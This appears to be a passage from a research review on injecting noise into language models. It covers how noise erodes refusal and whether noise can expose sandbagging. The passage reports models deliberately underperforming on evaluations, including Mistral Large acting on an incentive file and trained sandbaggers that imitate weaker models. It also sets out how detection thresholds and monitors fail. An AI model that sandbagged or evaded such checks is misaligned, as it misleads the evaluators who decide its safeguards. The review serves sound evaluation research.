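Weak noise may have affected refusal even where attack success stayed flat. Models refuse most AdvBench requests by a wide margin, and under the noise formula that Shewale and colleagues used, such refusals almost never flip until the typical disturbance is about half as large as the margin. Attack success can therefore stay flat and then rise as noise increases smoothly. However, the formula never gives a flip rate above 50%, so it can't explain why attack success climbs to nearly 100%. At that point, the noise must be doing more than pushing the model randomly toward or away from refusal.

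The basin also depends on the system prompt. Removing the prompt lowered the VISAGE score of an early Mistral-7B chat model from 74.1 to 20.8, but lowered Llama-2-7B's only from 85.3 to 80.7. A basin measured with one system prompt may therefore be much shallower when the model is used with another.

### Whether ability falls at the same point

Peng and colleagues also measured ability, using MMLU questions on mathematics, history and policy. The original model scored highest, and scores declined gradually as the noise increased. Inside the basin, ability fell while refusal held steady, but at the edge refusal collapsed much more suddenly than ability.

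Later work found that a model's capabilities can have a basin too. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added Gaussian noise to the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model. They tested general knowledge, school mathematics, coding and refusal of AdvBench requests. As the noise increased, each score stayed almost level and then collapsed.

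In Llama and Qwen, refusal lasted about as long as general knowledge, and coding broke earlier. In Mistral, refusal broke much earlier than general knowledge, so the claim that safety breaks first held only in Mistral.

The groups' ability curves may differ because of how each scored MMLU. Chen and colleagues had the models write answers and marked them right or wrong. Their curves became smooth when they used benchmarks based on answer probabilities. If Peng and colleagues scored MMLU from probabilities, their gradual decline could partly reflect the scoring method.

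Chen and colleagues also checked that their basins were not specific to a few directions. For Qwen2.5-7B, they concluded with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions left the AdvBench score unchanged at a noise level of 0.01. That conclusion requires testing at least 44 random directions, and more if any of them changes the score.

Other directions can be far more harmful than random ones. Chen and colleagues searched for the worst direction of the same length, and even the smallest step along it destroyed every ability they measured. A model that tolerates random noise may therefore not tolerate rounding error, which moves the weights in one particular direction.

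### Noise the size of rounding error

Kaya's random weight changes, which were as large as 4-bit rounding error, had almost no effect on compliance on average. Other experiments found much larger effects, but they don't necessarily contradict this result, because they differed in how strong the noise was, where it was added, whether it was redrawn or kept fixed, which models were tested, and how often those models complied without noise.

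The best-tested explanation is the strength of the noise. Simple 4-bit rounding in groups of 64 changes typical weights by about 9% of their size, or an α of about 0.09. That is less than a fifth of the strongest noise that Peng and colleagues used. If the edge of the basin lies beyond 0.09, noise of this size should leave refusals of plain requests almost unchanged. Shahani and Scheutz, and Liu and colleagues, also found small effects from weak noise and large effects from strong noise.

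Liu and colleagues tested both kinds of noise and 4-bit quantization in the same model, Llama-3-8B, so the three can be compared at similar levels of ability. The table shows perplexity, average accuracy on 11 tasks, and the share of replies to HarmBench requests that Llama Guard 3 labelled harmful. The noise levels use the researchers' own scales.

| Change | Perplexity | Task accuracy | Harmful replies |
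|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 67.8% | 8.3% |
| 4-bit weights | 9.0 | 65.3% | 18.3% |
| Activation noise, 0.05 | 9.6 | 65.0% | 12.0% |
| Weight noise, 1 | 10.4 | 64.9% | 11.0% |
| Activation noise, 0.08 | 12.3 | 60.6% | 19.3% |
| Weight noise, 2 | 20.8 | 59.9% | 22.3% |

When activation noise and weight noise reduced accuracy by similar amounts, they also produced similar rates of harmful replies. In this model, the overall damage seems to have mattered more than where the noise was added or whether it was redrawn.

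Four-bit quantization lowered accuracy about as much as the weakest noise of either kind but produced 6 to 7 percentage points more harmful replies. With about 300 prompts, that difference is a little over twice the standard error, and the other two measures of harm differ in the same direction. For Qwen2-7B, however, Llama Guard labelled fewer replies harmful with 4-bit weights (28.3%) than under the weakest activation noise (31.5%) or weight noise (32.7%). This fits Kaya's conclusion that the effect of rounding depends on the particular error and can be in either direction.

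Differences between models also matter, though no experiment has tested all these kinds of noise on a wide range of models. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B's refusal and general knowledge collapsed at about the same level of weight noise, which would leave no range where the model writes well but no longer refuses. Shahani and Scheutz also found no such range for this model under activation noise. Llama-3.1-8B had refusal and knowledge basins of similar size too, but it did write readable harmful replies under activation noise, so the basins don't predict every result. Both Chen and colleagues and Peng and colleagues report that larger models have wider basins, so the small models that Kaya used should have been easier to disturb than most of the others.

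Ceiling effects on refusal may also explain part of the disagreement. Most of the models in the activation-noise experiment complied with only 1% to 12% of requests before any noise, so their compliance had little room to fall. Yi started at 30% and rose by only 5 points. In the two settings where the effects of Kaya's random changes averaged close to zero, the models started at 18% and 45%, so compliance had room to move either way.

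Random noise doesn't always push a model towards compliance. Peng and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B on six jailbreak prompts, four of which worked on the original weights. Some slightly perturbed versions of the model resisted more of the prompts, and the researchers saw the same pattern in Vicuna. Six prompts are too few to measure the effect well, and attackers had designed them to work against the original models.

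Nobody has yet separated the effect of drawing fresh noise at each token from the effect of adding noise to activations rather than weights. Researchers could do so by reusing one draw of activation noise for every token and prompt, or by drawing new weight noise at each token. According to Shahani and Scheutz, Clymer and colleagues added a single noise vector to one middle layer, but they were looking for deceptive behaviour and did not compare its effect on refusal with that of fresh noise.

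## Noise injection as a test for sandbagging

Noise that weakens refusals is a problem for developers, but it might help evaluators detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. If noise can remove a restraint while leaving the underlying ability intact, it might also disrupt sandbagging and reveal the model's real score. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a test in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*. The test has raised the scores of several sandbagging models, nearly all of which the researchers had instructed or trained to fail. However, a higher score under noise may not prove sandbagging, because noise can also raise the score of a model that isn't sandbagging.

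### Why evaluators distrust low scores

Developers test new models for dangerous abilities and use the scores to decide what safeguards a model needs. A model that deliberately scored low could therefore reach the public with too few safeguards. Tice and colleagues point out that a developer could arrange the low scores, or the model could come to behave that way without anyone intending it.

Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* extends the worry about sandbagging to models that do safety work, such as looking for flaws in safety measures or monitoring other models. A model that sandbagged on this work would make people think their defences were better than they are.

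The usual way to bring out a hidden ability is to fine-tune the model on good answers, but evaluators may not have any for the hardest tasks. They could instead reward the model for successful attempts, though a sandbagging model might avoid making any. *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* raises this concern. The blog post is about fuzzing, which means adding noise to a model's weights or activations to see what unusual behaviour appears.

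Reading the model's written reasoning isn't a reliable check either. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites experiments in which frontier models wrote false reasoning and sandbagged unnoticed 16% to 36% of the time. It also cites a contest in which accuracy-only checks failed because the sandbagging models imitated weaker models' scores.

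Evaluators can use noise injection without example answers or honest reasoning from the model, but they need access to its weights. An outside evaluator who can only send prompts therefore cannot use it.

### Why noise might raise a score

The test rests on two premises. The first is that noise should not substantially improve a model that is already performing as well as it can, since random changes to well-trained weights mostly do damage. The second is that noise may disrupt deliberate underperformance before it damages the underlying skill. *Sandbag Detection through Model Impairment*, an earlier workshop paper from the same group, suggested that underperforming adds complexity and may be less stable under disturbance.

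A simple calculation shows what the second premise requires. Suppose a sandbagging model takes a test with four options per question. It knows every answer and always picks a wrong one. Let k be the probability that its skill survives the noise on a given question, and r the probability that its restraint survives. If the skill fails, the model guesses. If the skill survives and the restraint fails, it answers correctly. Assuming that the two fail independently,

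expected score = k(1 − r) + 0.25(1 − k)

| Noise | Skill survives (k) | Restraint survives (r) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Weak | 95% | 90% | 10.8% |
| Moderate | 90% | 30% | 65.5% |
| Strong | 20% | 10% | 38.0% |
| Overwhelming | 0% | 0% | 25.0% |

As noise increases, the score rises and then falls back to the level of guessing. If the restraint were as robust to noise as the skill, with both surviving 90% of the time, the score would be only 11.5%. A large rise therefore requires a range of noise levels that mostly removes the restraint but leaves the skill mostly intact. According to *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, Tice and colleagues found that noise helped only within a fairly narrow range.

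People often compare noise injection to getting a model drunk. A draft of the fuzzing post had "making LLMs drunk" in its title, and a reader commented that drunk people are less predictable but also more likely to reveal secrets. Noise injection can thus be called a disinhibition test, because it tries to weaken a trained or instructed restraint in the hope of revealing what the restraint held back.

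This is only an analogy, and nobody has shown that the mechanism is similar. Gaussian noise is untargeted, so it disturbs the weights that support a skill as well as any that support a restraint. The experiments on refusal also give no general reason to expect restraints to fail first, since refusal broke well before general knowledge in only one of the three models Chen and colleagues tested.

The complexity argument also has a weakness, because solving a hard problem is often more complicated than failing it, which a model can do by guessing. Another reader of the fuzzing post argued that deception is the more complex behaviour, but added that noise might then become ineffective on more capable models, or on very hard tasks, where it could destroy the ability to do the task long before it disrupted the deception.

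The same reader proposed quantizing deceptive models to see whether they became more truthful. That would be a much weaker test than noise injection, which applies several random errors to the weights at many strengths. Quantization applies only one fixed error, which may even strengthen the model's restraint.

### The procedure and the improvement ratio

Tice and colleagues first score the model without noise, then add weight noise and run the test again. They use 100 noise levels, up to a standard deviation of 0.01, and five noise vectors (sets of random numbers). The improvement ratio compares the best noisy score with the original one:

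improvement ratio = (best score under noise) / (score without noise)

In a layer whose weights have a typical size of 0.02, noise at the top level is half as large as the weights, which matches the strongest noise Peng and colleagues used to map the safety basin. Simple 4-bit rounding in groups of 64 would give the same layer a typical error of about 0.0018. The search therefore runs from noise much weaker than rounding error to noise that would badly damage many models. It has to cover a wide range because the evaluator doesn't know in advance at what noise level a restraint will fail, if at all.

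Suppose a model scores 30% without noise and its best score with noise is 60%. Its improvement ratio is 2, and an evaluator would suspect sandbagging. If another model goes from 60% to 63%, its ratio is 1.05, and the gain could easily be due to chance.

The ratio becomes hard to interpret when the original score is very low. Tice and colleagues report a ratio of 10.286 for Microsoft's Phi-3-medium. No score can exceed 100%, so the model must have scored below 10% without noise. The table shows how much the ratio depends on the original score. All the scores in it are invented except those for Mistral Large, which are reported.

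| Case | Without noise | Best with noise | Gain in points | Improvement ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest gain from a high start | 70% | 80% | 10 | 1.143 |
| Mistral Large | 66.6% | 100% | 33.4 | 1.50 |
| Large gain from a middling start | 35% | 72% | 37 | 2.06 |
| Large gain from a very low start | 7% | 72% | 65 | 10.286 |
| Very low start, then guessing | 7% | 25% | 18 | 3.57 |

The last row is the most problematic for the noise test. A score of 7% on four-option questions is far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model probably recognises the right answers and avoids them. If noise damages the model so badly that it can only guess, its score still rises to about 25%, a ratio of 3.57. The original 7% was already good evidence of sandbagging, but this rise reveals none of the hidden ability.

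A habit of choosing particular answer positions could have a similar effect. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* reports that models told to sandbag on multiple-choice questions tend to choose certain positions. If noise disrupted this habit, the score could move towards the 25% expected from guessing even if the model still didn't use what it knew. Evaluators should therefore check that the best score under noise is well above guessing before treating it as recovered ability.

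A large ratio can also leave most of the ability hidden. When researchers created the sandbagging themselves, they know how well the model performs without it and can calculate

share recovered = (best score under noise − score without noise) / (honest score − score without noise)

If a model scores 7% while sandbagging, 40% at best under noise, and 80% when honest, noise has multiplied its score by about 5.7 but recovered only 45% of the missing score. An evaluator who suspects sandbagging doesn't know the honest score, so the test is better for detecting that a score is too low than for estimating the honest score.

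### Instructions, passwords and an incentive in a file

Tice and colleagues tested three kinds of sandbagging. In the simplest, the prompt tells the model to underperform. This is easy to set up with any model that follows instructions, and the same model with an ordinary prompt serves as the baseline.

A test on a model prompted to sandbag is also weak evidence about a model that sandbags without being told to. The prompted model underperforms only because of an instruction, so noise could raise its score by making it worse at following unusual instructions. Agnihotri and colleagues found that quantization can affect instruction-following and other behaviour by different amounts, so it's plausible that noise sometimes weakens instruction-following while leaving knowledge mostly intact.

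Password-locked models are a harder case because the restraint is in the weights, not in a prompt instruction that the model could forget. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) introduced these models, which are trained to show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a set string. The researchers know the password, so they can measure the hidden ability exactly. *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* describes Tice and colleagues' results on such models as a partial unlocking.

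Even here, the researchers created the underperformance with brief extra training, so it may be shallower than sandbagging that develops over a long training run. Tests have also been much less successful on models deliberately trained to withstand this kind of probing.

In the third kind, the model comes across a file that gives it an incentive to do badly, but nobody tells it to do so. Tice and colleagues report this case for Mistral Large, which has about 120 billion weights, far more than the models this kind of research usually covers.

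The three kinds differ in how much the model has to work out for itself:

| Kind of sandbagging | Where the restraint comes from | What noise might break |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | An order in the prompt | Obedience to that order |
| Password-locked | Extra training | The check for the password, or the learned bad answers |
| Incentive in a file | The model's own response to what it reads | Noticing the incentive, or acting on it |

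Tice and colleagues also built a classifier that uses a model's response to noise to predict whether the model is sandbagging. It was right 96.2% of the time in their experiments, but it could be less accurate on kinds of sandbagging they didn't test.

A classifier this accurate would still raise many false alarms if sandbagging were rare. Suppose one model in 100 sandbags and the classifier errs 3.8% of the time on both kinds of model. Out of 10,000 models, it would correctly flag about 96 of the 100 sandbaggers and wrongly flag about 376 of the other 9,900. Only about one in five flagged models would be sandbagging. A flag would therefore be a good reason to investigate a model, but not enough to conclude that it had hidden an ability.

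### Mistral Large stopped mentioning the incentive

Mistral Large answered 66.6% of 30 problems correctly after finding the incentive to do badly. Its best result with injected noise was all 30 correct. In the successful runs, it no longer mentioned the incentive.

Luck is an unlikely explanation for the rise. If each noisy run had a two-thirds chance of getting each problem right, independently, it would get all 30 right about once in 192,000 runs. Even an evaluator who took the best of 500 such runs would see a perfect score less than 1% of the time. This calculation would understate the chance of a perfect score if the model decided once per run whether to hold back, because its 30 answers would then not be independent. But in that case, the noise would have changed the model's decision, which is what the test is meant to do.

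It is less clear how the noise changed the model's behaviour. The noise may have stopped the model from acting on an incentive it still recognised, which would fit disinhibition. Or it may have made the model overlook the file or fail to connect it with the problems. The model did not mention the incentive, which fits both explanations, perhaps the second slightly better.

An evaluator who only wants to know what the model can do may not care which explanation is right, because the model gets a full score either way. The explanation does matter for predicting whether the test would work on another model. If noise works by making a model miss a detail in its prompt, it wouldn't help with a model that has a lasting motive to underperform regardless of its prompt.

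One could test this by asking the noisy model what the file said. If it reported the incentive accurately and still scored 100%, the noise would have stopped it from acting on an incentive it still knew about. Another useful control would be to run the same noisy weights without the file, to see whether the model solves more problems even when it has no incentive to fail.

This is the only case in the paper where the model underperformed without being told or trained to, and the prompt that produced it was brittle. The case supports the claim that noise can undo underperformance a model arrives at by itself. It can't show how often this happens, and the researchers still supplied the motive.

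### Taking the best of many runs

The improvement ratio uses the best score obtained with noise, so it is likely to exceed 1 even when noise does nothing useful. It reached 1.143 among the normal models that Tice and colleagues tested.

Label churn explains how this can happen. Suppose a normal model scores 70 out of 100, and each noisy version changes the outcome on 10 questions, with gains and losses equally likely. The average net change is zero, but it varies between versions with a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2 questions. The expected best score rises with the number of independent runs:

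| Runs | Expected best score, 100 questions | Ratio | Expected best score, 1,000 questions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 1.00 | 70.0% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 73.7% | 1.05 | 71.2% | 1.02 |
| 50 | 77.1% | 1.10 | 72.2% | 1.03 |
| 500 | 79.6% | 1.14 | 73.0% | 1.04 |

The full search has 500 combinations of noise level and vector, but these aren't 500 independent runs. Neighbouring noise levels produce similar models if they use the same vector, and the strongest noise mostly lowers the score. The table still shows that chance could produce a ratio of about 1.14 on a small test, though this would be less likely on a longer one.

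A simple remedy is to split the questions in two. The evaluator uses one half to find the noise vector and level that give the highest score, then measures both that version and the original model on the other half. A version that scored highest by luck should fall back towards the original model's score, while one that has really stopped sandbagging should keep most of its gain.

Tice and colleagues found that more noise draws brought further gains. Some of this would be expected if only certain draws break the restraint. If each draw has a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 67% with five draws and almost 99% with 20. If each draw has only a 5% chance, it takes 59 draws to have a 95% chance of at least one working.

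But extra draws also raise the best score of a normal model, as the table shows. An evaluator who tries 50 noise vectors on a suspicious model therefore can't use a threshold set by trying five on normal models. The suspicious and normal models need the same number of draws, the same noise levels and a test of the same length.

### Models that improve without hiding anything

Besides selection, noise can raise an ordinary model's score by making the model better at the task. Gan and Isola (2026) found in *Neural Thickets* that random changes to the weights often improve large models at particular tasks, and that some of the gain carries over to new questions. These results challenge the premise that only a sandbagging model should improve much.

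They made 1,000 noisy versions of each of several Qwen2.5 models, with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights, and tested them on three kinds of reasoning problem. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.005, which is inside the range that Tice and colleagues search. For each model, they estimated the probability that a random change ε would improve the score s by at least a margin m:

solution density = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

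The density of better-performing versions around the original weights rose steadily with model size. Most noisy versions of the small models did worse than the original, while the large models had many that did better. If the same pattern holds for other tests, false alarms should become more common in larger models, which evaluators also worry about most.

The improvements were usually specific to a task. A version that did much better at arithmetic puzzles might do worse at chemistry. That makes it hard to recognise a sandbagging model from the pattern of gains, because a model that sandbagged on only one dangerous ability would also improve in one area under noise.

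Gan and Isola also combined noisy versions of a model to get better answers. They tested up to 5,000 versions on sample questions, kept the best 50, and had those vote on the answer to each new question. The largest gain was in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy rose from 10.8% to 63.6%, a factor of 5.9. This is far above the 1.143 that Tice and colleagues saw in normal models, even though nobody had asked the model to underperform.

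That figure comes from a vote among 50 models, not one noisy run, so it is not an improvement ratio in the original sense. Gan and Isola do report decent results from a single noisy version on some tasks. They also found that part of the gain came from better formatting. A model's score is artificially low if it finds the right answer but writes it in a form the scoring program rejects, and noise can correct the form by chance.

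Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the large gains and found a simpler explanation for them. They left all the weights alone and gave each version of the model its own fixed preferences between tokens. If ℓ is the list of scores that the model gives to every possible next token, version i uses

ℓ_i = ℓ + σε_i

where σ sets the strength of the noise and ε_i is a list of random numbers that stays the same for every token and every question. Each version then always picks the token with the highest score. On a set of harder mathematics problems, selection and voting among such versions raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, from 63.3% to 81.3%. The same method with noise in the weights reached 74.7%.

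Even this much noise wasn't always necessary. The table shows OLMo's accuracy on several tests with three methods: always picking the most likely token, taking a majority vote over randomly sampled answers, and using selection and voting among models with weight noise.

| Test | Usual single answer | Vote over random samples | Selection and vote under weight noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 92.1% | 91.7% |
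| School mathematics | 87.5% | 89.4% | 89.8% |
| Harder mathematics | 63.3% | 77.7% | 80.7% |
| Olympiad mathematics | 38.0% | 49.8% | 48.3% |
| Story endings | 65.2% | 65.3% | 65.6% |

On Countdown, ordinary sampling and voting produced the whole gain. The single-answer score understated what OLMo could do with several attempts. This is under-elicitation, where a model unintentionally scores below its ability. An evaluator who saw only that the two right-hand columns were higher than the first might wrongly suspect OLMo of sandbagging.

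Dufour and colleagues claim that these gains don't require useful changes to the weights, but they don't rule out that such changes exist. Either way, a normal model's baseline may not be its best performance, and the improvement ratio doesn't show whether a model failed deliberately, received a poor prompt or had only one attempt.

*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) helps explain when noise will improve a model's score. It tested 300 noisy versions of a model at each of several noise levels on Countdown and Sudoku. Before the model was trained on the task, stronger noise left the average score about the same but spread the scores out roughly in proportion to the noise, so a search for the best version would find a higher score as the noise grew. After 100 rounds of training, noise consistently lowered the score.

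The claim that noise should only lower a model's score fits a model that has already trained on the test task, but it can fail for a model that still has room to improve. The safest control would be a normal model of the same family and size with a similar starting score on the same test. A normal model that scores 90% is a poor control for a suspected sandbagger that scores 30%, because the normal model has much less room to improve.

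Most of the tests that Tice and colleagues used are multiple choice. The model needs to produce only a letter, so noise has less opportunity to repair poor reasoning, which may be why their normal models improved so little. The results are also weak evidence about long tasks, such as writing a working program, where noise can introduce a mistake at many points before the model finishes. A test that detects sandbagging on short questions could fail on the longer tasks that matter more for judging danger.

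### A replication in which only some noise draws worked

An independent replication, *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, tried the method on a different model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. It used the first 350 questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that aren't multiple choice. The replication was a final project for ARENA, a training course in AI safety research.

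The normal prompt described the model as a talented mathematician and told it to reason step by step. The sandbagging prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning but told the model to be much less capable at mathematics than usual. The experiment used five noise levels and ten random seeds, each producing a different noise vector, and tested every noisy model with both prompts.

Noise raised the sandbagging model's score a lot for some seeds but not for others. This confirms that the effect can occur outside the original models and tests, but it also shows that one noise draw isn't enough to clear a model. An evaluator who picked an ineffective seed would have seen no sign of sandbagging in a model that had been instructed to sandbag.

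The noise seems to have affected accuracy by changing how often the model skipped its reasoning. The model most often underperformed by skipping the reasoning and immediately writing a guess after the word "ANSWER:". Across the noisy models with the sandbagging prompt, accuracy was strongly related to how often they did this. With the normal prompt, the model rarely skipped its reasoning, however much noise was added.

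In this case, underperforming was simpler than solving the problem, which doesn't fit the theory that noise reveals ability because sandbagging is more complex. The results fit better with the idea that noise changed how the model began its reply. The model tended to reach the right answer when it started to reason, and usually failed when it started with "ANSWER:". Qi and colleagues showed that refusals can depend on their opening in much the same way.

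This interpretation suggests an easier test. An evaluator could write the first few words of a worked solution for the model and let it continue. If its score rose as much as it does under noise, the noise would have added little beyond a better opening. Dufour and colleagues' fixed token preferences would be another comparison, since they can change how a reply begins without changing the weights.

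Some failures took other forms. In one reply, the sandbagging model reasoned at length but treated an event that happened every hundred years as if it happened every year. In another, it chose a different reading of an ambiguous question. These mistakes might have been deliberate, but a model with 1.5 billion weights also makes such errors when it isn't sandbagging. The replication only speculates that the model exploited the ambiguity.

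A small amount of noise sometimes lowered the sandbagging model's score, while a larger amount of the same noise raised it. If the effect of noise were proportional to its strength, as Kaya found was roughly true of rounding error's effect on refusal, more of the same noise would have lowered the score further. If the program reused the same random numbers at every level, which the write-up does not state with complete certainty, the larger changes must have affected the model in a different way.

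Small changes in the prompt's wording also strongly affected whether the model sandbagged at all. If the instruction to sandbag is weak or unstable, noise can look more powerful than it is, because almost any disturbance might make the model stop following the instruction. A useful control would be to reword the sandbagging prompt several times without adding noise. If some rewordings raised the score as much as the best noise draw did, the recovery would reflect a fragile instruction more than a special effect of noise on sandbagging.

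*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports a second confirmation of the original effect in models instructed to underperform, using noise added through small extra matrices instead of independent changes to every weight. It then examines models whose training had made the underperformance much harder to remove.

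## Harder tests of noise injection: trained sandbaggers and hidden secrets

Noise has often raised the scores of models instructed to underperform. It has raised the scores of models trained to underperform much less, and these small rises look much like those in models that aren't hiding anything. Researchers have also tested whether noise reveals secrets other than hidden ability, such as a hidden goal. It sometimes made a model more likely to tell the truth, but in the hardest case fewer than one reply in 100 revealed the secret.

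### A contest with two trained sandbaggers

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* describes the hardest of these tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran it with the research organisation FAR.AI and the AI company Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging and on which tests, without knowing how the red team had made them.

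Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were sandbaggers based on Llama-3.3-70B. Cedar underperforms on most of the tests by imitating the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The red team trained it to match the small model's probabilities for every possible next token, so its mistakes look like a weaker model's genuine errors. A string of otherwise unused tokens at the start of the prompt unlocks its full ability. Oak underperforms only on a set of hacking exercises. Its password is the indentation of the list of available tools. It does badly with the usual four spaces and better with two.

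The other three were benign, but the red team had made them look suspicious. Baobab overused double negatives, Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning, and Yew was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B padded with layers that do nothing.

The blue team first spent 160 hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and checking the models' activations for signs of deception. It classified only Oak correctly. It put a 95% probability on Yew being a sandbagger and recommended Cedar as the only model fit for release. In another 80 hours, during which it could also train the models, it correctly changed its mind about Cedar and Maple but wrongly cleared Oak, so it had two of the five right. The team may have exaggerated its probabilities, because winning required at least 90% on every sandbagger and at most 50% on every benign model. One blue team and five models are also too few to give a reliable detection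 rate for any method.

### What noise did to Cedar and Oak

The blue team never used noise. The researchers tried it after the contest, when they knew which models were sandbagging, so even a good result wouldn't have shown that the blue team could have won with it.

They added the noise to each weight matrix W as the product of two thin random matrices, A and B:

noisy weights = W + σBA

where σ sets the strength. This changes all the weights but only in a few independent directions.

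The improvement ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where it was performing well (p = 0.018). With the same kind of noise, models that had merely been told to sandbag typically reached a ratio of about 2.

The last comparison is slightly unfair to the method, because Cedar and Oak could not have reached a ratio of 2. The table shows their accuracy in the contest on the five tasks where they withheld at least 5 points, and the ratio that would have resulted if noise had restored all the accuracy that the password does.

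| Model and task | Normal prompt | With password | Original Llama-3.3-70B | Ratio for full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, general reasoning | 75% | 90% | 89% | 1.20 |
| Cedar, hacking exercises | 31% | 58% | 56% | 1.87 |
| Cedar, difficult science questions | 37% | 45% | 49% | 1.22 |
| Cedar, tic-tac-toe | 59% | 96% | 100% | 1.63 |
| Oak, hacking exercises | 28% | 41% | 56% | 1.46 |

Full recovery would have given an average ratio of about 1.48. If the reported average covers much the same tasks, noise produced about a fifth of the possible gain. Cedar's ratio did reach as much as 1.25 on the reasoning and science questions, about what full recovery requires there. But Cedar also improved under noise when the researchers had already unlocked it with the password, often by almost as much.

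### Why no threshold works

To use the improvement ratio, an evaluator needs a threshold above which a model counts as suspicious. Choosing one is very difficult because the ratios vary so widely: they were 1.094 ± 0.116 on sandbagged tasks and 1.038 ± 0.076 on the others. The ± figures must be standard deviations, since a difference of 0.056 would not be significant if they were standard errors.

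If both sets of ratios followed bell curves, different thresholds would give roughly the following results. (The real ratios probably have a longer upper tail, because each is a best score.)

| Threshold | Sandbagged tasks flagged | Other tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 65% | 44% |
| 1.10 | 48% | 21% |
| 1.143 | 34% | 8% |
| 1.20 | 18% | 2% |

The third threshold, the highest ratio that Tice and colleagues saw in a normal model, would miss two thirds of the sandbagged tasks here. A randomly chosen sandbagged task would have a higher ratio than a randomly chosen other task only about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

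Even the difference between the averages may arise partly because scores can't exceed 100%. A model that already scores 90% can't have a ratio above 1.11, and one that scores 96% can't have a ratio above 1.04. Tasks on which a model performs well will therefore tend to have lower ratios, whether or not noise affects sandbagging.

A deeper problem is that noise can also raise scores that are low because of under-elicitation. Oak's results on the hacking exercises show how sandbagging and under-elicitation can both lower the same score. The original Llama scored 56%, while Oak scored 41% with its password and 28% without it. Oak was therefore withholding 13 points, and the red team's training had accidentally lowered its score by another 15. An evaluator would see only the 28% and any rise that noise produced, and could not tell which shortfall the noise had reduced.

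*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* tested this by comparing each improvement ratio with how far the model had fallen below the original it was made from. The correlation was 0.74, so the shortfall accounted for about 55% of the variation in the ratio. The relationship was similar for locked and unlocked models. Noise seems to show that a model can do better, but not whether anyone, including the model, intended it to do worse. For example, the red team had not trained Oak to sandbag on general reasoning, but the training had left it 8 points below the original there, and noise raised its score considerably.

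Oak's large improvement at tic-tac-toe under noise is hard to use as evidence for the method. The paper's appendix describes tic-tac-toe as a task where Oak sandbags, but according to the main text, Oak sandbags only on the hacking exercises, and the contest left Oak out of tic-tac-toe because too many games ran out of time.

Comparing a suspicious model with the original would help. The researchers did this with special prompts instead of noise, and the sandbaggers generally gained more than their originals did. But an outside evaluator would rarely have an equally capable version of the model that is known to be honest.

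### Training on one correct demonstration

The most successful method in the contest was ordinary training on one transcript per task. In each transcript, a stronger model solved a problem that the suspicious model usually failed. The blue team trained the suspicious model on that transcript up to 64 times and kept the version with the largest gain. The table includes results that the researchers added after the contest, when they had time to train on the hacking exercises.

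| Model and task | Sandbagging? | Before | After one demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, general reasoning | yes | 75% | 92% |
| Cedar, hacking exercises | yes | 31% | 59% |
| Cedar, science questions | yes | 37% | 54% |
| Oak, hacking exercises | yes | 28% | 64% |
| Baobab, science questions | no | 55% | 65% |
| Yew, science questions | no | 26% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general reasoning | no | 61% | 71% |
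| Maple, tic-tac-toe | no | 5% | 59% |

Every sandbagger ended up performing at least as well as it did with its password. On average, noise fell far short of this. The researchers think noise might have come close, but only with great effort, because each task needs many runs at different strengths and seeds, and these are expensive for long tasks.

As a way of detecting sandbagging, however, training has the same weakness as noise. Benign models improved too, and Yew's score rose by a larger factor on the science questions (1.35) than Cedar's did on general reasoning (1.23). Maple's score rose because the tic-tac-toe opponent always plays the same way, so a model can win by copying the moves in the demonstration. A gain can also be larger than the amount a model was withholding. Oak had been withholding only 13 points on the hacking exercises but gained 36, because the training also repaired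 the accidental damage.

Developers who only want to know how well a model can perform may not need to distinguish deliberate shortfalls from accidental ones, because training removes both. The researchers therefore recommend training the model on correct examples before measuring dangerous abilities. Knowing that a model had been sandbagging would still matter, because it would be evidence about how far to trust the model elsewhere.

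The demonstration has to come from the right task. Training Cedar on one science question also raised its score on the hacking exercises by 17 points, because Cedar sandbags on nearly everything. But Oak's gains hardly carried over between tasks, and the blue team wrongly concluded that Oak wasn't sandbagging after training it only on other tasks. For open-ended work such as research, nobody may be able to write a correct demonstration. A model that sandbagged deliberately could also perform well whenever it recognised that it was being trained and keep sandbagging otherwise.

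### Changing one direction instead of adding noise

Later researchers have compared noise with more precise changes. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, looked for the direction in a model's activations that separates honest from sandbagged answers. They ran the model on the same questions in both conditions and subtracted the average activations. If v is that direction at unit length and h is the activation, the method changes h to

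h − (h·v)v + tv

This replaces h's component along v with t, the average component when the model is honest. The first two terms are the subtraction that Arditi and colleagues used to switch off refusal. Le and colleagues applied the change at up to five layers, which they chose to make the sandbagging model's answers match the honest ones as closely as possible.

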